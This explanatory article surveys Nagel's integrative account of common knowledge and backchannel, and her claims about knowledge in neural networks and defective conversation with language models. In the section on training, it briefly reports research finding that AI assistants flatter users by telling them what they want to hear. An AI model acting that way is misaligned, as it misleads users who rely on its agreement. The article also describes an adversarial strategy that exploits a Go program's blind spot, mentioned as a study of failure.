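Researchers disagree about how much mindreading conversation requires. Some experiments suggest that working out other people's mental states is slow and tiring, yet many theories of language require speakers to do it constantly. In "Mindreading in Conversation" (*Cognition*, 2021), Nagel and Evan Westra argue that the two bodies of research are about different things. Tracking what others know or don't know about the real world is fairly easy, they say, and people do it all the time when they talk. Attributing a belief is harder and rarer because the listener has to keep a second picture of the world separate from their own.

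Language offers some support. Nagel notes that one can say "she knows where the ball is" but not "she thinks where the ball is", and that the contrast holds across languages. A speaker who doesn't know the answer to a question can therefore treat someone else as an expert on it and ask them. A chimpanzee seems to do something similar when it can't see which container holds food but follows the choice of a person who can.

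The conclusion Westra and Nagel reached by reinterpreting existing experiments helps explain how easily friends talk, but it leaves a problem. When two friends discuss something openly, each usually knows more than just that the other knows it, because it is out in the open between them.

### The iterative model of common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates mutual knowledge with a class in which every student arrives already knowing that the teacher will be late, but each thinks that nobody else knows. If one student then says aloud that the teacher will be late, this becomes common knowledge.

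On the standard account, the iterative model, common knowledge is an endless series of facts about individuals. A group has common knowledge of *p* if everyone in the group knows that *p* (E*p*), everyone knows that everyone knows it (EE*p*), and so on without end.

Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, uses an example to show why anyone would want so many levels. Alice and Bob are in separate wings of a prison. The locks fail if she presses button X and he presses button Y when the bell rings at noon on Sunday, but anyone who presses alone faces disaster. Each learned this from the same blueprint in the library, at different times. Alice shouldn't press, since she has no reason to think that Bob knows about the fault. If she sees secret footage of him reading the blueprint, she should still hold back, because he may not know that she knows, and so may not press. If he sees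 footage of her, she can worry about whether he knows that she has seen footage of him. More footage adds a level each time but leaves a similar worry, whereas a phone call would settle the matter at once.

Defenders of the model accept that friends don't run through endless thoughts about each other. They say that the higher levels are only potential, or that people ignore them because they take effort to work out. Williamson's deeper objection rests on his view that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it, so knowledge needs a margin for error.

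Suppose Alice reads a sign and then walks slowly backwards. She knows what it says at five metres but not at two hundred. To know at some point that she knows what it says, she needs a margin, meaning that she must still know what it says one small step further back. According to what philosophers call the KK principle, anyone who knows something can also know that they know it. If so, whenever Alice knows what the sign says at one point, she also knows it one step further back, and repeating this reasoning leads to the false conclusion that she knows it at two hundred metres. Williamson concludes that the principle is false. Each further level of knowing that one knows needs another margin, as do levels that involve other people's knowledge, so human beings can't have endless levels.

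Daniel Greco draws the opposite lesson, keeping both the KK principle and the iterative model. He points out that economists and linguists explain much of social life by common knowledge, and that these explanations would have to be abandoned if arguments like Williamson's were sound. Nagel suggests that Williamson's defenders can reply that experiments often don't support these explanations, though she admits that a conflict with so many disciplines could cause some doubt. According to its abstract, *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) accepts the sceptical arguments but keeps the theories as descriptions of ideally rational people rather than ordinary ones.

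Harvey Lederman's scepticism about common knowledge starts from the imprecision of perception and doesn't depend on rejecting the KK principle. In a simplified example, Alice and Bob look at a pole three metres tall, and each can judge height only to within ten centimetres. Alice knows that it is at least 2.9 metres tall. For all she knows it is exactly 2.9, and then Bob would know only that it is at least 2.8. So she knows that he knows that it is at least 2.8, and she knows that he knows that she knows that it is at least 2.7. Each level lowers the figure by another ten centimetres, so the thirtieth establishes only that the pole is at least zero metres tall. Lederman extends the argument to every subject and concludes that people have no common knowledge of anything substantial.

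He also doubts that the usual examples, such as hearing a conversation or looking around on a walk, all involve the same state of mind. Nagel thinks he overlooks what connects them, which is the interaction that common knowledge requires. Someone who secretly overhears a conversation doesn't share the secret with the speakers, and two people who stroll along unaware of each other don't see the view together.

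### The integrative model

Nagel therefore starts from the group, which her integrative model treats as the knower. A group commonly knows something when its members are united in a single factive state of mind. In a comparison she borrows from Williamson, small triangles can approximate a circle as closely as one likes, but a circle isn't made of triangles. Similarly, more and more levels of individual knowledge may approximate common knowledge without constituting it.

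The basic group is two people talking. The speaker makes a claim, and the listener evaluates it through backchannel, short signals given while the speaker is talking or just after.

- "Oh", "okay" or "yeah" accepts the claim, and the pair now judges that the bridge is closed.
- A flat "mm" makes it open between them only that the speaker has said so.
- "Huh?" means that not even this is open between them, and the speaker has to repeat it.
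- "No" blocks the claim but doesn't commit the pair to the opposite. For that, the listener has to become the speaker and make a case.

Neither person alone controls what the pair accepts. If the listener believes the news but gives only a doubtful "mm", both people know that the bridge is closed, but they don't know it together. Both people must also be sincere in accepting the claim, and it must be true, not merely by luck. Otherwise the pair has at most a shared belief.

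According to Nagel, both people attend together to the bridge, while the speaker notices the listener's "okay" individually. The speaker can then carry on without acknowledging the "okay", which avoids a return to endless levels in which each acknowledgement needs another. The "okay" often comes during eye contact, when each person sees the other and is seen at once, without having to reason about the other's thoughts.

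Listeners produce these signals often. In a large collection of recorded video calls, they produced a backchannel word about every four seconds and nodded or shook their heads about every three. The signals also affect speakers. Janet Bavelas and colleagues asked people to tell a story about a narrow escape to listeners who had to press a hidden button at every word beginning with "t". The distracted listeners gave fewer signals and almost never an "oh" or "wow". The speakers told their stories badly, with choppy endings and repeated explanations of why the danger had been real. This is good evidence that listeners help shape a conversation, but it doesn't show whether the speaker and listener together are a knower.

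### Rewards and curiosity

Bavelas compares two people in conversation to plotters who synchronise their watches. Any time will do, as long as both watches agree. Nagel thinks this leaves out the reason for talking. If two friends agree that a restaurant is open and find it shut, their disappointment affects what they will say and accept next time. This is reinforcement learning, and over many conversations people learn which subjects they can trust a stranger on, such as the stranger's own job or pets, and how to spot situations in which someone has a reason to lie.

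However, planning takes up only about a tenth of adult conversation, and most gossip is never put to a test like the locked restaurant. Nagel appeals to curiosity to explain these cases. In "Natural Curiosity" (2024), as she summarises it in the common knowledge paper, she argues that a desire to gain knowledge and an appetite for surprise are the same thing. People learn when their expectations fail, and surprise signals that failure. Someone who enjoys surprise will keep looking for weak points in their picture of the world and correcting them.

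In backchannel, the brief responses people make while someone else is talking, listeners save "oh" for something that overturns an expectation. In one of the recorded calls, a man tells a stranger that he lives in Wichita, Kansas, and she replies "yeah", although she can't have known it. She has no particular expectation about his home town, so the news changes little. Storytellers get a string of "yeah" and "uh-huh" while they set the scene, and they work towards an "oh wow". Speakers can also learn from telling a story that puzzled them, because the listener may be able to add to it.

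Curiosity is less convincing as a guarantee of truth, because a shocking lie about a colleague is as surprising as a shocking truth, and a listener may never find out which it was. Nagel can reply that listeners have some protection, since speakers must lay groundwork for an improbable story before anyone accepts it, and habitual liars lose their audience. Both protections depend on people discovering falsehoods often enough to learn from them.

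### Can a pair know more than its better member?

On the iterative model, a group can't commonly know anything that its least informed member doesn't know. Nagel claims that on the integrative model, a group can do better than its best member working alone.

Her main evidence comes from experiments on the senses. People judge which of two metal bars is wider by sight, by touch, or by both together. Sight is usually better than touch, but the two together are better than sight, because the brain gives more weight to the more precise sense. If the errors of the two senses are independent, and σ stands for the typical size of an error, the best possible combination obeys

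1/σ²(both) = 1/σ²(sight) + 1/σ²(touch).

If sight is typically off by 3 millimetres and touch by 4, using both reduces the typical error to 2.4 millimetres, so touch helps even though it is less accurate.

The experiments concern two senses in one person. Nagel calls the analogy rough and cites no experiment that compares two people together with the better of them alone. The closest result she cites is that people who take part in a conversation understand the speaker better than people who overhear it. The formula also applies only if errors are independent, so two friends who read the same false report gain nothing by agreeing.

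She has two further arguments. The first is that both people must accept a claim before the pair does, so the pair has higher standards than either person alone. If a woman says that her dog is at home, a listener who has just seen a car hit it can stop the pair from accepting a falsehood. But a mistaken listener can block a truth in the same way, as Nagel acknowledges, so higher standards don't always produce more knowledge.

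The second is that two people who are each fairly confident may together reach knowledge that neither had, as when one makes a hesitant remark and the other says "yes, exactly". If they start with even odds and each has independent evidence that favours a claim by four to one, their combined evidence favours it by sixteen to one, a probability of about 94%. But high confidence isn't enough for knowledge, whether one person has it or two. A lottery ticket can be far more than 94% likely to lose, and many people still won't say that its owner knows it will.

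Even a clear experimental advantage for pairs would not settle whether a pair is itself a knower. After they talk, each person has heard the other's evidence, so each may now know something new individually. A critic could explain the improvement by pooled evidence and the joint action by good coordination, without a third knower. Nagel's best reply is the prison example, in which adding individual knowledge never seems to give Alice and Bob what a phone call would. But two people who wrongly agree that a restaurant is open can coordinate just as smoothly, at least until they arrive and find it closed. To show that pairs have a factive state of their own, Nagel would need, as in the dispute over the burglar, cases in which shared knowledge explains later behaviour better than a shared, confident and well-supported belief does.

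The hardest case for the model is a loudspeaker announcement in a waiting room. Everyone seems to know together what it said, although nobody looks at anyone or says "mm". Williamson suggests that people assume by default that others know the obvious facts around them, and that this may be enough for them to coordinate. Nagel agrees, and adds that people learn this default from earlier conversations. They have found that others notice loudspeakers and ignore the pattern on the carpet. That is plausible, but the people in the waiting room are then only individuals with similar expectations, who exchange no signals that would unite them into one knower. Nagel leaves a full account of such cases for later work. The paper is due to appear in a volume on Williamson's philosophy, with a reply from him.

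## Artificial neural networks and conversation with language models

Nagel has made two separate claims about artificial intelligence. In 2021 she argued that people can properly credit some artificial neural networks with knowledge. These are computer systems that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. Her examples were systems that play Go and systems that recognise faces. She made this claim more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and it doesn't commit her to the view that a chatbot knows anything. In 2025 and 2026 she argued that large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are poor conversation partners because their backchannel is defective.

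### Go programs and face recognition

In the abstract of *Knowledge and Knowledge Attribution in Neural Networks* (2021), Nagel considers how people write about neural networks, for example that AlphaGo Zero "discovered a remarkable level of Go knowledge during its self-play training process" and that FaceNet learns to recognise people from photographs. She asks whether this language is only a metaphor, or a mistaken habit of treating machines as human, and argues that the parallels between machine and biological learning justify it. She adds that these parallels offer a new perspective on what knowledge is and why people attribute it to one another.

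AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, began with the rules of Go and random play. Its network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses these to search ahead as it plays games against itself. Training then adjusts the network's connections to bring the estimates closer to the actual results and the move probabilities closer to what the search favoured. AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, but it rediscovered standard sequences that human players had worked out over centuries.

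FaceNet, which Google researchers published in 2015, converts a photograph of a face into 128 numbers that work like coordinates. Training uses three photographs at a time: *a* and *b* show the same person, and *c* shows someone else. It adjusts the connections until

distance(*a*, *b*)² + margin < distance(*a*, *c*)².

After a great many comparisons, photographs of the same person end up close together, even for people who were not in the training set.

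Nagel doesn't list the parallels with biological learning in the abstract, but her paper on common knowledge suggests what they might be. She writes there that the most basic human learning mechanisms rely on prediction error. She thinks this process, together with curiosity, produces "representational states whose stable existence depends on their truth", and she counts such states as knowledge. AlphaGo Zero's estimates are somewhat similar. If the program rates a position as winning but keeps losing from it, training will change the rating, whereas a printed book of Go openings may contain the same information but doesn't correct itself.

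One difficulty is that these systems can fail in surprising ways. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program that learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero and plays better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games. Its best-known strategy is to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late. If knowledge requires that one could not easily have been wrong, KataGo doesn't know that such a ring is safe even when it is. But Nagel's comparison with eyesight suggests that KataGo may still know that a group is safe in the positions that usually come up.

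Nagel argues that knowledge is a mental state, so if FaceNet knows whose face is in a photograph, it has a mental state. Many people would take this as a reason to deny that FaceNet knows anything. Nagel could accept that the network has a very simple kind of mind, or say that networks have knowledge in a weaker sense than people do. She doesn't choose between these in the abstract.

### Do language models know anything?

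If the right kind of learning is enough for knowledge, whether a language model knows something depends on what its training rewarded. A Go program that misjudges a position tends to lose. A language model first learns to predict the next word in human-written text, which rewards it for predicting a popular mistake as much as for predicting the truth. Developers then train it on human ratings, and on mathematics and programming problems that are much more like Go because a computer can check the answers. So a model might know some mathematics but only repeat what people say about history. This conclusion follows from the general approach of the 2021 talk, but Nagel has not stated it as her view.

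In *From task structures to world models*, Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul (2024) call the knowledge of language models "instrumental knowledge", because a model gains it by using next-word prediction as an instrument. They distinguish it from people's "worldly knowledge", which rests on structured models of how the world works. They think a language model could also recover worldly knowledge to some degree.

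Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson answered Yildirim and Paul in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024). They object that Yildirim and Paul treat a language model as an agent when it is only a model. They also deny that a system could get causal understanding merely from being able to predict. The second objection matters for Nagel, who relies heavily on prediction in her account of learning. She could answer that AlphaGo Zero also acts, and that its training depends on the results. That reply wouldn't help with FaceNet, which only sorts photographs.

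Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked on the philosophy of AI at Toronto until 2025, thought that machines lack something more basic. According to the University of Toronto Department of Philosophy's *Philosophy News*, he distinguished reckoning, or calculation, from judgment, which requires a system to "care about what it is processing". He argued in a 2019 book that AI was unlikely to become capable of judgment. His friend, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, completely disagreed with him about the nature of intelligence. Smith's distinction is about intelligence, but someone could argue that knowledge also requires caring, in which case no amount of error correction would be enough. That requirement seems too demanding, because people know plenty of trivia that they don't care about.

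*Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* defends the opposite view, that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense." Sceptics would then have to name a test that a system without understanding would fail. The essay also treats much of intelligence as a matter of dialogue, and suggests that learning complex sequences and interacting socially may be enough for general intelligence. Nagel also thinks dialogue is important, but she argues that language models are bad at part of it, which is easier to test than whether they care.

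Some of the disagreement is about the word "know". In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Constanza Fierro and colleagues worked out what several philosophical definitions of knowledge would require of a language model. They also asked 100 philosophers and computer scientists which definitions they preferred and whether such models can know anything. A model that gives a true answer and is consistent about what follows from it may satisfy a definition of knowledge as true belief, but not one that also requires justification. Experts' preferences among definitions don't establish whether the right kind of learning is enough for knowledge.

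People may also be able to learn from a chatbot that knows nothing. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats its output as make-believe, in which users pretend that someone is telling them things. They can still gain knowledge through what Mallory calls "quasi-testimony", which he connects with how people learn from scientific instruments. Someone can learn the temperature by reading a thermometer, for example.

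The instrument has to be reliable, however. CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, describes a research programme on whether AI systems are instruments or "genuine knowers", and whether they come so close to serious error that people who believe them are right only by luck. If a chatbot gives the correct date of a battle but could easily have invented one, the user is in the same position as the woman who looked at the stopped clock. How often this happens depends on the system and the question, so it could become less common as systems improve.

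### What Nagel thinks is missing from the conversation

Nagel's later claim is about what happens between a person and a language model while they talk. On 24 October 2025 she spoke at the University of Toronto's *Who's Afraid of AI?* (2025) conference, on a panel with the novelist Jeanette Winterson and Leif Weatherby, who directs a digital theory lab at New York University. According to the conference programme, the panel was to discuss how machine minds relate to human minds, and what people can learn about one from the other. Four days later Nagel gave a lecture in Norway titled *Conversations with Machines* (2025).

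The University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?* reports Nagel's remark on the panel that anyone who talks to a language model for a while may feel that "there's something that we do that they don't do," even though one might expect models to be better at conversation than people because they have read all the books and have massive vocabularies. To demonstrate, she had a conversation with Winterson in front of the audience, complete with nods, "oh" and "yeah". She described AI as operating in "broadcast mode", predicting the text of an exchange rather than engaging with the other person. She also pointed out that developers update a model's parameters, the strengths of its connections, every six months or so. The model doesn't learn during a conversation as people learn from each other.

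The last remark is true of the parameters, but a language model can still use whatever came earlier in the same conversation. If a user says that her sister is called Ruth, the model can use the name ten messages later, and many chatbots also save notes for later conversations. But one conversation that goes badly usually doesn't change the model's general habits. In Nagel's account, people's signals are trustworthy because people do change their habits after such conversations.

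The fullest statement of her argument is the abstract of *Metacognition and backchannel in conversation*, a talk she gave to the Jowett Society in Oxford and at a conference in Nebraska. Her CV dates the Nebraska talk to April 2025 but lists it among her talks of 2026. Metacognition usually happens within one person, as when someone notices that they aren't sure of a name. Nagel argues that backchannel serves the same function for two people building common knowledge.

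According to Nagel, language models are "compromised" in their backchannel because of their training and cognitive architecture, which makes conversations with them less valuable as a source of knowledge. She thinks the effect is subtle when a person talks to a language model and much more striking when two machines talk to each other.

Nagel's Romanell Lecture of 16 February 2026, "Natural and Mechanical Conversations", is on the same subject, and she lists it as forthcoming in the *Proceedings and Addresses of the American Philosophical Association*. In Toronto that April, she spoke about curiosity in human and machine conversations, and in June she gave a talk called "Conversations with Machines" in Baltimore. Her current research grant, worth $131,036, is called "Epistemic Constraints for Artificial Neural Networks". The title could refer to conditions that a network must meet to know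 something, or to limits that engineers should build into it.

### Training and architecture

Nagel's work on human conversation suggests how training could cause the problem. In the common knowledge paper, Nagel notes that transcribers often leave out nods and sounds such as "mm". A model trained mostly on written text is therefore exposed to few of these signals, and to none of the nods.

Training on human ratings may make things worse, because people like it when others agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants consistently tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The assistants they tested are now old, but the finding shows why a "yes" alone isn't enough. Suppose a user thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If a careful listener says "yes" to 80% of true claims and 20%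 of false ones, the "yes" raises the probability to 80%. If a flattering listener says it to 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, the "yes" raises the probability only to about 51%.

An ordinary text chatbot receives a whole message and then writes a whole reply. It can't react while the user is typing, and the user can't change the rest of a reply by saying "huh?" halfway through. Human speakers adjust to their listeners as they talk. After a "mhm" they tend to move on to the next event in a story, and after an "oh" they tend to say more about what they have just said. Nagel cites an experiment by Jackson Tolins and Jean Fox Tree that confirmed this by artificially swapping the two kinds of signal.

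The differences between people and language models may be a deeper obstacle. In Nagel's account, two people can act together without reasoning about each other's thoughts because they have "parallel cognitive equipment", which the same signals activate in both of them. A person and a language model don't have similar equipment, so even a perfectly timed "okay" might not unite them as it unites two people.

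People can learn from each other by letter and text message without live backchannel signals, such as nods in the middle of a sentence. So the lack of these signals can't be the whole difference between writing to a friend and writing to a chatbot. Nagel suggests that people adapt their face-to-face habits when they text. If so, what matters is whether a reply such as "oh, really?" reflects a real evaluation, however late it arrives.

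### Could better systems fix it?

Engineers have already solved part of the architectural problem. In 2024 the French laboratory Kyutai released Moshi, a speech model that handles its own speech and the user's as two parallel streams, so it can listen while it talks and doesn't have to wait for the user to finish. But such a system still has to choose the right sound and the right moment to make it.

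Choosing when to speak is hard because it depends on what the other speaker is saying. Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job of knowing when to chime in on a conversation* (2024) describes research on when a listener could take a turn. According to the psychologist JP de Ruiter, researchers long thought that intonation and pauses were the most important cues. But when people hear only the melody and rhythm of speech, they can no longer tell when they could take a turn. A system that only waits for a pause will therefore often misjudge when to speak.

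Qian and Skantze (2026), in *Aligning Backchannel and Dialogue Context Representations via Contrastive LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that most computational researchers have tried to predict when a backchannel should come, and few have studied how its wording and tone convey meaning. They first train language models further on dialogue transcripts, so that the models represent the context well. They then use contrastive training to place contexts and backchannels in a shared space, much as FaceNet does with faces, moving those that belong together closer and the others apart. A surprised "oh" should end up near the contexts in which people say it.

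This addresses one of Nagel's complaints, since a system could use such a space to pick a suitable response or interpret a user's "yeah". Simply adding more signals probably wouldn't help much. In the video calls Nagel uses, listeners rated highest by their partners nodded on 25% of the speaker's turns, compared with 21% for those rated lowest.

But a system may say "oh" at a suitable point without being surprised. When a listener says "oh" out of surprise, the speaker learns where that listener's understanding was weak. If a system says it because people usually do at that point, the speaker learns only what would surprise a typical listener.

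Developers could try to connect the signal to the model's own predictions. A language model assigns a probability *p* to each possible next word, and −log₂ *p* measures how unexpected the word was. A word with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits. But an odd way of stating a familiar fact also gets a high score, while a shocking claim in ordinary words may get a low one. The model would need to measure how unexpected the speaker's claim is, not just the wording.

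To be curious in a useful way, a machine also has to favor surprises that it can learn from. Researchers have built programs that earn a reward whenever their predictions fail, which makes them explore. But such a program can get stuck in front of a television that changes channels at random, because it keeps earning rewards for failing to predict the next picture, even though it learns nothing.

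Nagel expects defective backchannel to be most obvious when two machines talk, and there is some evidence that such conversations go wrong. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked freely, most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity or similar themes by the thirtieth turn, often with profuse thanks. Neither copy did much to steer the other back to ordinary subjects. Defective backchannel could explain this, but so could the copies' identical training, which gave them the same tendencies.

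Shared errors would limit what two machines could learn from each other even if their signals were perfect. If two equally good judges each have a typical error of σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ√((1 + ρ)/2).

If two independent judges each have a typical error of 4 millimetres, averaging their estimates reduces the error to about 2.8 millimetres. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, as they might for two copies of one model, averaging reduces it only to about 3.9. Using two different models would help with correlated errors, but not with empty agreement.

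Nagel's criticism is less serious for machines that work together on a program or a proof, because they can run the program or have a computer check the proof. A failed test exposes a mistake as a listener's "no" would, even if neither machine disagrees with the other. The criticism is most serious for subjects such as history, politics or a user's personal problems, where the machines have no such test.
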